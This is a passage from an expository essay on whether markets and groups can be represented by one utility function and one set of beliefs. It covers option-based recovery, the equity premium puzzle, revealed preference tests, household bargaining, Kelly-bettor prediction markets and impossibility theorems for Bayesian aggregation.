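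Their own version of recovery lets the analyst specify the permanent component in advance. In the growth example, an analyst who knew that relative risk aversion was 2 could work out the 55%, but relative risk aversion is one of the things recovery was supposed to find.

Some people may not need to separate beliefs from tastes. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued in 2012 that policymakers should base their outlooks on risk-neutral probabilities. These give a disaster more weight if it is more likely or if money would be more valuable when it happened, and a policymaker has reason to care about both. They are a poor answer to Wentworth's question, though, because he asked for the utility function and the probabilities separately.

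### Tests on index options

Jackwerth and Menner tested recovery on S&P 500 options from 380 monthly dates between April 1986 and December 2017. Their basic version used 111 states. For each date they recovered a probability distribution for the index's return over the following month and compared it with the actual return. If the distributions were right, the actual return should fall in each tenth of the distribution in about a tenth of the months.

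Four statistical tests strongly rejected the recovered distributions, and the recovered means and variances did not predict later returns and volatility. The tests did not reject probabilities based on a representative investor with constant relative risk aversion, or probabilities based only on the previous five years of returns. This is weak support for a market utility function, because the method based on past returns passed without using one.

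The basic version often assigned high prices to implausibly large jumps and implied extreme interest rates in some states. When Jackwerth and Menner ruled these out, the recovered kernels became almost flat, as if investors were nearly risk-neutral. Using a market example in *The Ross Recovery Theorem and The Term Structure of Interest Rates*, Mu (2022) likewise found that accounting for interest rates left the recovered probabilities close to the risk-neutral ones.

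Jackwerth and Menner could not reject a version that used machine learning to force many state prices to zero. They attribute this partly to very noisy probabilities, which make any method harder to reject. When they added reasonable economic constraints, they rejected this version too.

One reply to the theorem's practical problems is generalized recovery, which Jensen and colleagues published in 2019. It doesn't require the missing rows of the price matrix. If the economy is in a boom now, and q(t) stands for today's prices of coins that arrive in t years, then Ross's form of the kernel implies

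q_boom(t) × z_boom + q_slump(t) × z_slump = δᵗ × z_boom

Each expiry date gives one such equation. In the two-level example, the unknowns are δ and the ratio of the two z's, so one-year and two-year prices are enough. In general, the analyst needs at least as many expiry dates as states, or a kernel with only a few adjustable numbers. This method avoids estimating prices for states that the economy isn't in, but in this form it still leaves out the permanent component. According to Jackwerth and Menner, Jensen and colleagues rejected their own model in a test of its distributions, and found that it predicted volatility better than returns. Jackwerth and Menner had independently developed a similar method, which also failed their tests.

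The most favourable evidence comes from trading. Audrino, Huitema and Ludwig (2021), in *An Empirical Implementation of the Ross Recovery Theorem as a Prediction Device*, used options from 2000 to 2012 to decide when to invest in the S&P 500. Jackwerth and Menner describe the resulting strategies as profitable, but note that Audrino and colleagues did not test whether returns follow the recovered distribution. A recovered quantity could help investors time the market even if it does not represent what anyone believes.

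### The pricing kernel puzzle

Jackwerth and Menner's recovered kernels repeatedly rose and fell as the index increased. A risk-averse person values an extra coin less as they get richer, so the kernel should only fall. Economists had already found rising stretches without Ross's method, by dividing state prices from options by probabilities estimated from past returns. *Optimal measure preserving derivatives revisited* (2022) credits the discovery to three papers from 2000 to 2002, by Aït-Sahalia and Lo, by Jackwerth, and by Rosenberg and Engle. The finding became known as the pricing kernel puzzle.

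To see why this is a puzzle, suppose an index has three equally likely values:

| Value of the index | State price | Kernel | Payoff of the index | Payoff of an alternative portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 100 | 110 |
| 110 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 110 | 100 |

The pricing kernel rises between index values of 100 and 110. The index costs 99.2, and the alternative portfolio costs 98.8. Both pay 90, 100 or 110 with equal probability, so anyone who cares only about their final wealth should choose the cheaper one. But investors as a group must hold the index, because it comprises all the assets that exist. A representative agent whose utility depends only on the value of the index would not hold it at these prices.

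The most popular explanation is that people also care about volatility. Suppose an extra coin is worth 0.9 in a calm month and 1.3 in a turbulent one. If 90% of the months with a 2% rise in the index are calm, the average kernel for those months is 0.94. If only 30% of the months with a 12% rise are calm, the average is 1.18. Large falls also tend to happen in turbulent months, so the kernel is U-shaped when plotted against the return. *Option Pricing with Time-Varying Volatility Risk Aversion* (2022) describes a 2013 model by Christoffersen and colleagues that works this way.

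On this account, the market could still have a risk-averse representative, whose utility depends on more than the index. Ross similarly notes that in his own theorem, marginal utility must fall as consumption rises but need not fall as the stock market rises.

The kernel's shape also changes over time, which a fixed aversion to volatility can't explain. *Option Pricing with State-dependent Pricing Kernel* (2021) reports that it is usually U-shaped over long periods but has sometimes been hump-shaped. Both papers therefore let the price of volatility risk vary. The shifts in a market's risk aversion described in the previous section might also contribute. Models with this extra freedom fit the data better, but they also make it easier to explain whatever shape the kernel has.

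A rival explanation is that investors give too much weight to unlikely events. If they price options as though a 2% chance were 4%, the estimated kernel for that event will be twice as high as it would be from their tastes alone. Overweighting both large gains and large losses would produce a U-shaped kernel. Polkovnichenko and Zhao estimated such weights in 2013 and found that they also vary. In their estimates for 2004 to 2007, investors gave unlikely events too little weight.

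If investors do this because they are wrong about the odds, the market could still maximise expected utility with mistaken beliefs. If they know the odds but weight them differently, they violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, and no expected utility function describes their choices. Option prices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The cheaper portfolio might also be unavailable. *Optimal measure preserving derivatives revisited* points out that real options markets are neither complete nor free of trading costs. Ross also mentions that investors who own shares may buy a lot of options that pay out in a crash. If other traders can't easily take the opposite side, option prices may partly reflect this demand rather than the beliefs or marginal utility of the market as a whole.

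Recent evidence suggests that the puzzle depends on how soon the options expire. *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests For Shape Constraints* (2025) compares monthly options with options that expire on the day they are traded, at four levels of market volatility. With monthly options, its tests do not reject a steadily falling kernel at any level, though this doesn't prove that the kernel falls. With same-day options, the estimated kernel has a pronounced U shape except when volatility is highest. Probability weighting doesn't obviously explain this difference, since unlikely events happen over a month as well as over a day.

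## Fitting one utility function to national and household data

National accounts record what a country's consumers bought and the prices they paid. An economist can therefore ask whether one consumer with fixed tastes could have made all of a country's purchases over several decades, and can ask the same about a family's purchases. The answer depends heavily on which utility functions the economist considers.

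### Revealed preference tests on whole countries

In 1982, Hal Varian showed how to run a full revealed preference test on national data and applied it to US consumption in the decades after the Second World War. He found no violations of the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which extends the weak axiom to the longer cycles described earlier. A cycle violates GARP only if at least one bundle in it cost strictly more than the one the consumer turned down.

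As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation without the aggravation?*, explain, a theorem by Sydney Afriat gives this result its meaning. Purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some increasing, concave utility function could have produced them. One can check this by looking for a utility level uₜ and a positive value of an extra coin λₜ for each period t, such that for every pair of periods

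uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

Here pₜ and xₜ are the prices and purchases in period t. Because the utility function is concave, the utility of any other bundle can exceed that of xₜ by at most λₜ times its extra cost.

Later studies mostly agreed with Varian. Swofford and Whitney (1987), in *Nonparametric Tests of Utility Maximization and Weak Separability*, added leisure and money holdings to US consumption per person and found that the quarterly data were still consistent with utility maximisation. But *Revealed Preference and Time Series Analyses of U.S. Macroeconomic Aggregates* (2004) reran Varian's tests on US data compiled with old and new accounting methods and found that some of the earlier conclusions changed with the accounting method.

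Researchers have also tested weak separability, a stronger assumption that modellers need in order to study one group of goods without the rest. A group is weakly separable if people's ranking of bundles within it doesn't depend on how much they have of anything else. Using newer methods, Hjertstrand, Swofford and Whitney (2016) found in *Mixed Integer Programming Revealed Preference Tests of Utility Maximization and Weak Separability* that several standard definitions of money meet this condition.

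A country that passes GARP has at most a demand representative over the observed period. Gorman, quoted by Cherchye and colleagues, said this representative consumer is as likely as not to be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable".

### Growing incomes make the test easy to pass

Passing is also weak evidence when incomes grow. Take the shopper from the first section, who has 10 coins in week 1, when an apple costs 1 coin and a loaf costs 2. In week 2 the prices swap. Suppose the shopper has no tastes at all and splits each week's budget at random, with every split equally likely:

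| Budget in week 2 | Chance that the random shopper violates GARP |
|---|---|
| 10 coins | 11% |
| 15 coins | 7% |
| 20 coins or more | 0% |

With 20 coins, the shopper can afford in week 2 anything they could have bought in week 1. If they choose something else, that shows only that they prefer it, so no pair of purchases can be inconsistent. Relative prices change fourfold in this example. If apples became only 10% more expensive and loaves stayed the same price, a 10% rise in income would make a violation impossible.

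*Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference* says that in national data, incomes move a lot and relative prices move little, so budget lines rarely cross. A failed consistency test would also be hard to interpret, because an economist couldn't tell whether individuals were inconsistent or whether consistent individuals with different tastes didn't behave like one consumer in aggregate.

A test's power is its ability to detect behaviour that doesn't maximise utility. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring it by applying the test to simulated consumers who choose at random from the real budgets. If most of them pass, a real consumer's pass is weak evidence of utility maximisation. Researchers often weaken the test further by tolerating small violations. The shopper in the first section, who could have afforded each week's rejected bundle with a fifth of their money left over,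 would pass if the researcher ignored waste of up to 20%. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) describe a tension between deciding how large a violation to forgive and judging whether a test that found no violations was demanding enough.

Household data help because households face more varied budgets. *A Household-Based, Nonparametric Test of Demand Theory* (Famulari, 1995) increased the test's power by comparing only bundles with similar total cost. *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) measured how close households' choices come to satisfying the theory, accounting for how demanding each household's budgets were.

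Cherchye and colleagues ran a stricter test than GARP on totals, using a panel of Spanish households. They took the households whose own purchases were consistent and tested whether these could all have the parallel, straight Engel curves that Gorman's condition requires. They rejected this for the whole sample and for small groups of households alike in age, schooling and other observable traits. When they instead sorted households by tastes, they needed many types. So a country's total purchases can look like those of one consumer even though its households are far from meeting the condition that would guarantee this for every division of income.

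### The equity premium puzzle

GARP allows any increasing, concave utility function. A model that makes numerical predictions needs a particular one, and the usual choice in finance is constant relative risk aversion:

U(c) = (c^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

Here α is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, asked whether a representative agent with this function could explain the returns on US shares and safe short-term debt. After inflation, shares returned an average of 6.98% a year between 1889 and 1978, and the debt returned 0.80%. The difference, the equity premium, was 6.18 percentage points.

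In Mehra and Prescott's model, the agent consumes everything the economy produces. Consumption either grows by 5.4% in a year or shrinks by 1.8%, which matches the mean and variability of US consumption growth. They tried every α up to 10 and every discount factor up to 1, and kept the combinations that gave a riskless return between 0% and 4%. The largest equity premium they could produce was 0.35 percentage points.

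A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, α is 10, and the agent doesn't mind waiting. The kernel in the previous section's pricing equation is then consumption growth to the power −10, which is about 0.59 in a good year and 1.20 in a bad one. A safe bond that pays one coin next year therefore costs about 0.895 coins and returns 11.7%. Shares return 13.1%, so the premium is still only 1.4 percentage points, and the riskless return is nearly fifteen times the actual one.

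The riskless return is so high because α determines both how much the agent dislikes risk and how much they dislike consuming more in some years than in others. Since consumption usually grows, an agent with a high α would like to borrow to consume more now, and only a high interest rate discourages them. Mehra and Prescott therefore suggested that the real puzzle might be why safe debt returned so little.

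The limit of 10 on α matters because, as Mehra and Prescott conceded, a very large α and small changes to the consumption process can produce almost any pair of returns. They based the limit on earlier estimates, most of which were near 1 or 2. Fischer Black sent them an example with α equal to 55. Someone with that coefficient would give up almost 9% of their consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10%. Other changes to the model made little difference. When shareholders bore all the risk in the economy's output but received only a tenth of that output on average, the premium rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

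Prescott later doubted that the gap was so large. *Average debt and equity returns*, which he wrote with Ellen McGrattan, accounts for taxes, regulation and the cost of holding a diversified portfolio, and uses long-term savings instead of short-term debt. By this measure, the peacetime gap over the last century was less than 1 percentage point, with shares returning a little under 5% and debt almost 4%. This explanation does not require people to have unusual preferences, but it applies to long-term savers and does not explain why anyone held short-term debt that paid so little.

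### Repairs with one agent and with many

Some economists kept the single agent and changed its utility function. Recursive preferences separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time, so a risk-averse agent no longer has to demand a high interest rate. But if consumption is as smooth as in the US data, the agent must still be very risk-averse to demand a large premium. Habit models make utility depend on how far consumption exceeds the level people are used to. If someone consumes 100 and is used to 80, a 10% fall removes half of the excess. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 on the excess, this person treats small gambles over their total consumption like someone with a relative risk aversion of 10.

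Others kept the usual utility function and changed the agent's beliefs. Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors fear a rare economic collapse, which could make shares look risky even if the sample contains no collapse. As with option prices, matching the premium doesn't show which combination of tastes and beliefs investors have.

Mehra and Prescott expected the solution to come from dropping one of the model's other assumptions. They doubted that differences between people would be enough, because Constantinides had shown that a complete market of different people still has an equilibrium representative. But if people can't insure against losing a job or a business, each person's consumption may vary much more than the total. Shares that do badly when many people suffer such losses would then have to offer a large premium. Constantinides and Duffie's model, described earlier, works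 this way. In some other models, many households own no shares, so total consumption is the wrong measure of shareholders' risk. In others, young people who want to buy shares can't borrow to do so.

### Stable workers and an unstable representative

Mankiw, Rotemberg and Summers (1985) fit a representative household to data on work and wages and found that its estimated tastes were unstable and often made no economic sense. Economists often interpret such results as a sign that wages don't adjust and people can't work as much as they want. An, Chang and Kim (2009), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy*, tested another explanation by simulating an economy in which every market clears and nobody's tastes change.

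Apart from a constant, each worker's utility in a quarter from consumption c and hours h is

c^(1−σ)/(1 − σ) − ψh^(1+γ)/(1 + γ)

where σ determines how quickly extra consumption loses value, γ how quickly extra hours become more unpleasant, and ψ the overall dislike of work. All workers have a σ of 1, which gives logarithmic utility, and a γ of 2.5. They differ only in wealth and productivity. They can't insure against becoming less productive, and can borrow only up to about half of an average worker's annual earnings. In each quarter they either work a third of their time or don't work at all. The only shocks to the whole economy are changes in productivity.

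An and colleagues simulated about 100,000 quarters and estimated σ and γ as if one household had made all the choices. They used the conditions that such a household would have to satisfy when it trades consumption against leisure and this quarter against the next. For comparison, they repeated the exercise with a true single household and with economies that had only one of the two complications. These are the estimates from using the conditions together, with samples of 640 quarters for the simulations and 160 for the US:

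| Source of the data | σ | γ |
|---|---|---|
| True values for each simulated worker | 1 | 2.5 |
| One simulated household | 1.01 | 2.65 |
| Workers without insurance who choose their own hours | 0.86 | 2.63 |
| Fully insured workers with all-or-nothing hours | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Workers without insurance and with all-or-nothing hours | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| US economy, 1964–2003 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

With both complications, the estimated γ was close to zero, and the estimates from single conditions were −0.14 and −0.24. A household with a negative γ would find each extra hour less unpleasant the more it worked, and would often work longer when wages were low. In these long samples, a statistical test rejected the model of a single optimising household 98% of the time. The estimate of σ from the saving condition alone was only 0.64, so an economist would think people were less risk-averse than even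 the least risk-averse of them.

Neither complication does this alone. When workers choose their hours freely, their consumption and hours tend to rise and fall together, so the errors from adding them up stay small. When workers have full insurance, the economy behaves as if it maximised an equally weighted sum of their utilities, with the most productive people working. That sum is a valid utility function, but it makes the representative agent about three times as willing as any individual worker to vary hours with the wage.

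With both complications, a person works only if their wealth is below some threshold. Total hours then depend on how many people are near the threshold, which an economist can't work out from the average wage and total consumption. Hours and wages are loosely related in the simulation, with a correlation of 0.23, as they are in US data, where it is 0.39. Wages that adjust slowly could also produce the US estimates, so the simulation doesn't prove that they have the same cause. But it does mean that nonsensical estimates for one household aren't enough to show that markets fail to clear or that anyone's tastes have changed.

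### When inequality looks like a change of taste

Modellers often handle this kind of misfit by letting the representative household's tastes vary at random. Suppose two people earn the same wage, consume 100 coins a day and work 6 hours. Each has logarithmic utility from consumption and a γ of 1, so their hours are inversely proportional to their consumption. Now suppose the first suffers a loss they couldn't insure against and consumes only 50, while the second consumes 150. The first will work 12 hours and the second 4. Average consumption and the wage haven't changed, but average hours have risen from 6 to 8. A modeller who sees only the averages would conclude that the representative household now dislikes work a quarter less.

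An and colleagues credit Scheinkman and Weiss with showing in 1986 that incomplete markets can add a random term to aggregate preferences. In the simulation where workers choose their hours freely, this term varies only 9% as much as output, but it matters more when people must work either a fixed number of hours or none.

Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2009), in *Financial Frictions, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, fitted a full representative-agent model to data from a simulated economy of this type and found that the model's preference shocks absorbed the aggregation error. Berger, Bocola and Dovis (2023) measured similar terms with US household data in *Imperfect Risk Sharing and the Business Cycle*. They estimated that imperfect risk sharing accounts for only about 7% of output volatility on average, though it can matter much more when interest rates can't fall any further. So a modeller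 predicting output in normal times can often ignore it, at least if their model of the economy is right.

### Couples and singles

A household is small enough to test whether a single utility function fits badly because of the individuals or because of combining them. Most studies of demand use the unitary model, which treats a family as one consumer. If this model failed because people don't maximise utility, it should fail for people who live alone as well as for couples.

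In 1998, Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori compared single people and couples using Canadian surveys of household spending. They estimated the Slutsky matrix, which records how purchases of each good respond to each price when income rises just enough to compensate for the price change. For one utility maximiser the matrix is symmetric, so the price of fish affects purchases of rice as much as the price of rice affects purchases of fish. They could not reject symmetry for single people, but they rejected it for couples. Couples also spent a given budget differently depending on which partner had earned it.

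Browning and Chiappori then tested the collective model, in which each partner has their own utility function and the couple reaches Pareto efficient decisions. Chiappori and Ekeland apply the same assumption to groups in general, including groups whose members share goods or care about one another's consumption. An efficient couple acts as if it maximised

u₁ + μu₂

where μ is the second partner's weight. If μ never changed, this would be the utility function of a single consumer. But prices and incomes can affect how much say each partner has. Once income has compensated for the price change,

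effect of price j on good i = symmetric part + (effect of μ on good i) × (effect of price j on μ)

The couple's Slutsky matrix is therefore a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank one, meaning a matrix in which each entry is the product of one number from each of two lists. With at least five goods, data can violate this restriction. The model makes a similar prediction about anything that affects only μ, such as who earns the income when the total stays fixed. If one such change raises spending on clothing twice as much as on food, every other such change must affect them in the same ratio.

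The Canadian couples' data did not reject any of these predictions. The collective model is easier to satisfy than the unitary one, so this result is weaker evidence for it than the rejection of the unitary model is against a single consumer. A British reform gives more direct evidence that who receives the money affects how a family spends it. In the late 1970s the government ended a tax allowance that mostly raised fathers' take-home pay and paid cash to mothers instead. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales found in 1997 that after the change, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's.

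Adams and colleagues (2014) extended the comparison to saving in *Consume Now or Later?*. They asked whether households make inconsistent choices over time because individuals' tastes change or because partners differ and renegotiate. When they allowed for two decision makers, they could explain the vast majority of observed behaviour without any change in individual tastes. This fits Jackson and Yariv's result that a group can be inconsistent when its members differ in patience, even if each member is consistent.

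Households can fail tests of utility maximisation for reasons other than bargaining. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018) argue that ignoring errors in recorded prices and purchases can lead researchers to reject utility maximisation too often, and offer a test that allows for such errors. Pooling different households can also produce failures. Famulari (2006) found that the leisure and spending choices of demographically similar US households clearly violated GARP, but each household may have been consistent and the tastes may have differed between them.

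### No utility function, or one that changes

The shopper in the first section violates GARP over two weeks, but each week's purchases alone are consistent with some utility function. One can therefore explain away any violation by assuming that tastes changed between purchases. A shopper with a new utility function every week could buy anything. A changing utility function helps to predict behaviour only if we can predict its changes from something other than that behaviour.

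The collective model does fairly well by this standard. It attributes every departure from single-consumer behaviour to one weight, and economists can measure things that should affect that weight, such as each partner's income. The preference shocks in a representative-agent model do worse if a modeller calculates them from whatever the rest of the model doesn't explain. They are more informative when economists tie them to data on inequality and risk sharing, as Berger, Bocola and Dovis did.

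In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010) simulated an economy of workers who differed from one another under several tax and spending policies, and fitted a representative agent to the data from each. The agent's estimated tastes changed with the policy, although no worker's did, and this biased predictions about the effects of new policies. Lucas's critique had led economists to adopt representative agents, but it applied to this one as well. An economist could fit a utility function to the data under each policy, but would need to know how policy affected the distribution of work and wealth before using that function to predict the effects of the next policy.

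## Whether a group can share one set of beliefs

Wentworth asked for a market's world-model as well as its utility function. Traders often disagree about what will happen, so a market's world-model would have to combine their probabilities. In one kind of betting market, prices do this very well. But when the members of a group differ in both beliefs and tastes, there is generally no single set of probabilities and single utility function that respects everything they agree on.

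### Bettors who add up to a Bayesian

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study a market in claims that pay one coin if some event occurs. Each trader maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy called Kelly betting. If the price is m and a trader gives the event a higher probability p, they stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on it. If p is lower than m, they stake (m − p)/m against it. Bets on the two sides balance when the price is

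m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where wᵢ is trader i's share of the total wealth. The price is therefore the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs.

Suppose Eva and Finn have 60 coins each. Eva thinks the event has an 80% chance and Finn thinks it has a 40% chance, so the price is 0.60. Eva stakes half her wealth, 30 coins, and Finn stakes a third of his, 20 coins. The winner takes all 50. They then bet on another event of the same kind:

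| | Eva's wealth | Finn's wealth | Price in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the event occurs | 80 coins (2/3) | 40 coins (1/3) | 0.667 |
| If it doesn't | 30 coins (1/4) | 90 coins (3/4) | 0.500 |

A single observer who at first thinks Eva and Finn are equally likely to be right about the chance would arrive at the same numbers. Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the weight on each opinion by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the event occurs, ½ × 0.8 and ½ × 0.4 become 2/3 and 1/3, which are also Eva's and Finn's shares of the wealth, and the observer's next prediction is also 0.667. The match is exact for any number of Kelly bettors, because trader i's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ/m if the event occurs and by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

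Neither Eva nor Finn has changed their mind. The distribution of wealth is again the market's internal state, but here it serves as a world-model, because it records how well each opinion has predicted events so far.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders, who started with equal wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about an event with a true chance of 50%. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds in which the event had occurred. After 15 rounds, when the event had occurred 10 times, the distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who initially considered every possible chance equally likely.

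The market also predicts fairly well when none of the traders is right. Suppose a forecaster gets a penalty of ln(1/x) each round, where x is the probability they gave to what happened. Let L be the market's total penalty, treating its prices as forecasts, and let Lᵢ be trader i's. A trader who starts with a share wᵢ of the wealth ends with a share of wᵢe^(L−Lᵢ). A share can't exceed 1, so the market's total penalty can't exceed the trader's by more than ln(1/wᵢ). With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total penalty is at most 4.6 higher than the best trader's, however long they bet.

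But wealth can also change hands for reasons unrelated to evidence. If Eva had given Finn 20 of her coins before the first bet, the price would have been 0.53 instead of 0.60, though nobody had learned anything about the event. The market updates like a Bayesian only if bets alone change how wealth is distributed.

### When traders have other attitudes to risk

The result also depends on logarithmic utility. Beygelzimer and colleagues say that no general description covers markets without Kelly bettors. Suppose Eva and Finn start with equal wealth, bet on one round at a time, and the event occurs in the first round:

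| Utility function | Price in round 1 | Price in round 2 | Bayesian prediction in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (relative risk aversion of 1) | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 0.610 | 0.644 | 0.675 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.684 |

The last column is for an observer who divides their confidence between Eva's and Finn's opinions to match the price in round 1, then applies Bayes' rule.

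With constant absolute risk aversion, the price is a geometric average of beliefs. If Eva and Finn are equally risk-averse, the prices for the two outcomes are the square roots of 0.8 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.6 (0.566 and 0.346), rescaled to add up to 1. People with this utility function stake the same number of coins however rich they are. Eva's winnings therefore give her no extra influence on the price, and the outcome does not change how much each person's beliefs count.

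Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the amount the Kelly strategy recommends. This is equivalent to staking the full Kelly amount for a belief between their own and the market's. In a simulation of 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the full amount, the true chance stayed constant, but the price kept fluctuating long after the observed frequency had settled down. The price closely followed a frequency in which each outcome counted 4% less than the one after it, as though older evidence were less relevant.

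### Consensus beliefs in asset markets

The same question arises for ordinary assets, where people also face risk in their total wealth. In *Belief aggregation for representative agent models* (Zimper, 2022), everyone has the same utility function but may differ in wealth and beliefs, and markets are complete. Zimper looks for the beliefs of an equilibrium representative who also has that utility function. If everyone has constant relative risk aversion γ, the representative's probability of state s is proportional to

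(Σ (λᵢπᵢ(s))^(1/γ))^γ

where πᵢ(s) is person i's probability of the state and λᵢ is their Pareto weight. When γ is 1, this is the wealth-weighted average, which Mark Rubinstein had derived in 1976. When γ is 2, it gives the 0.610 in the table.

Outside the logarithmic case, earlier formulas by Rubinstein and by Jouini and Napp produced numbers that don't add up to 1. For example, Eva's and Finn's geometric averages add up to 0.91. Zimper rescales them to add up to 1. This doesn't affect choices if people consume at only one date. If they also consumed earlier, the missing 9% would make the representative seem more impatient than the people it represents.

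In a companion paper on trade over several periods, Zimper finds that prices rule out arbitrage (riskless profit at no cost) exactly when the representative updates by Bayes' rule. The market with a relative risk aversion of 2 doesn't contradict this, because Eva and Finn could bet on only one round at a time. If they could trade claims on whole sequences of outcomes in advance, the prices would fit a single Bayesian whose initial beliefs were not a weighted average of Eva's and Finn's.

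A consensus belief is less informative than it sounds. An economist generally has to solve for the equilibrium before finding it, as with Negishi's representative. If traders have different utility functions, the economist must also choose one for the representative, and the consensus belief depends on that choice. In incomplete markets, prices may not determine the consensus belief. Zimper also notes that, with logarithmic utility, unequal wealth will generally bias the consensus, even if traders' errors cancel out in a simple average.

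### Why a group can't respect every agreement

A representative with consensus beliefs reproduces market prices, but a group that makes decisions for its members should also prefer whatever they all prefer. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that when everyone agrees on the probabilities, if the group and its members all maximise expected utility and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

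In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) allowed beliefs to differ too. They considered procedures that derive the group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from its members' values. They proved that if such a procedure respects unanimous beliefs and guarantees Pareto efficient decisions, it must adopt one member's beliefs.

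Two people are enough to show the problem. Suppose Eva is 90% sure that a cake in a closed box is red, and Finn is 90% sure that it is green. Someone offers them two deals, measured in units of each person's utility:

| | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | Eva gains 1 | Eva loses 8 | Eva: 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1; Finn: 0 |
| Deal 2 | Finn loses 8 | Finn gains 1 | Finn: 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1; Eva: 0 |

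Each deal benefits one person, in that person's own opinion, and doesn't affect the other person, so the group has no reason to turn either deal down. Eva and Finn agree about the odds of a coin toss, so by Harsanyi's theorem the group's utility must be a times Eva's plus b times Finn's, for some nonnegative weights a and b. Let q be the group's probability that the cake is red. If a is positive, the group is willing to accept deal 1 only if q − 8(1 − q) ≥ 0, so q must be at least 8/9. If b is positive, it is willing to accept deal 2 only if (1 − q) − 8q ≥ 0, so q must be at most 1/9. Since q can't meet both conditions, a or b must be zero.

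If b is zero and q is 0.9, the group has Eva's preferences. It never rejects something that both Eva and Finn strictly prefer, but it is indifferent to deal 2, which Finn wants and Eva doesn't mind. So even a dictatorship fails if the group must strictly prefer any deal that someone wants and nobody minds.

In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) proved in Savage's framework that the weaker conditions lead to dictatorship and the stronger ones leave no solution. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish had reached a related result for two people in 1989. The theorems require members' beliefs and tastes to differ enough. According to the 1993 version of *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, there may be other solutions if, for example, one member's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. A market of thousands of traders might contain many such coincidences, but they would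 not necessarily make another solution possible.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The impossibility depends on requiring the group to respect every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that this demands too much. In their example, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both want to fight. If they both thought the odds were even, each would expect −2 and neither would fight. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't cite the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped. They call such agreement "spurious unanimity", a term from a paper that Mongin wrote in 1997 and published as Mongin (2016).

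Eva and Finn's first bet has a similar flaw. Both have logarithmic utility and expect to gain from the bet, but it lowers the sum of their utilities from 8.19 to 8.07 if the event occurs and to 7.90 if it doesn't. The market's price looks like the belief of a single Bayesian, but a Bayesian who gave both traders' utilities equal weight would forbid the bet that produces this price, however likely they thought the event was.

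Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow its members only when they agree on the probabilities of all the relevant events. In that case, if all the members are indifferent between two options, the group must be too. The group meets this requirement exactly when its utility is a linear combination of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of their probabilities.

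Surprisingly, a condition about shared beliefs determines how to combine different ones. The proof starts with events that everyone gives a 50% chance. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if such an event occurs and winning it if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a 50% chance. If there are enough events to choose from, this makes the group's probability of any event a fixed linear combination of the members' probabilities. The condition doesn't rule out negative weights or dictatorship, but Gilboa and colleagues say that further conditions can.

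Fixed averages can give inconsistent results when the group learns something, though. Suppose Eva gives a recession an 80% chance and Finn gives it 40%, so their equally weighted average is 60%. They then read a gloomy report, and agree that such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if a recession is coming and a 30% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, Eva's probability rises to 89% and Finn's to 57%, for an average of 73%. But applying Bayes' rule to the group's original 60% gives 75%.

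*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows how a group can avoid such conflicts. Any continuous rule that satisfies a minimal unanimity condition and makes the group an expected utility maximiser that updates by Bayes' rule must combine members' utilities linearly and their beliefs geometrically. The geometric average of Eva's and Finn's beliefs rises from 62% to 77%, whether the group averages before or after reading the report.

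The group can also keep the linear average and let the weights change. Before reading the report, Eva gave it a 54% chance of appearing and Finn gave it 42%. Multiplying their equal weights by these numbers and rescaling gives weights of about 0.56 and 0.44. The weighted average of their updated beliefs is then 75%, as Bayes' rule requires. The Kelly market works the same way, except that the weights change as money moves between traders.

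### Letting the weights follow the predictions

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) use changing weights to respect even the agreements that Gilboa and colleagues would disregard. They had in mind a machine that acts for several people or countries, but their result covers any agent that follows a policy chosen in advance. In their example, the agent sees a cake and must either split it between two people or give it all to one of them. Each person's utility is 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none.

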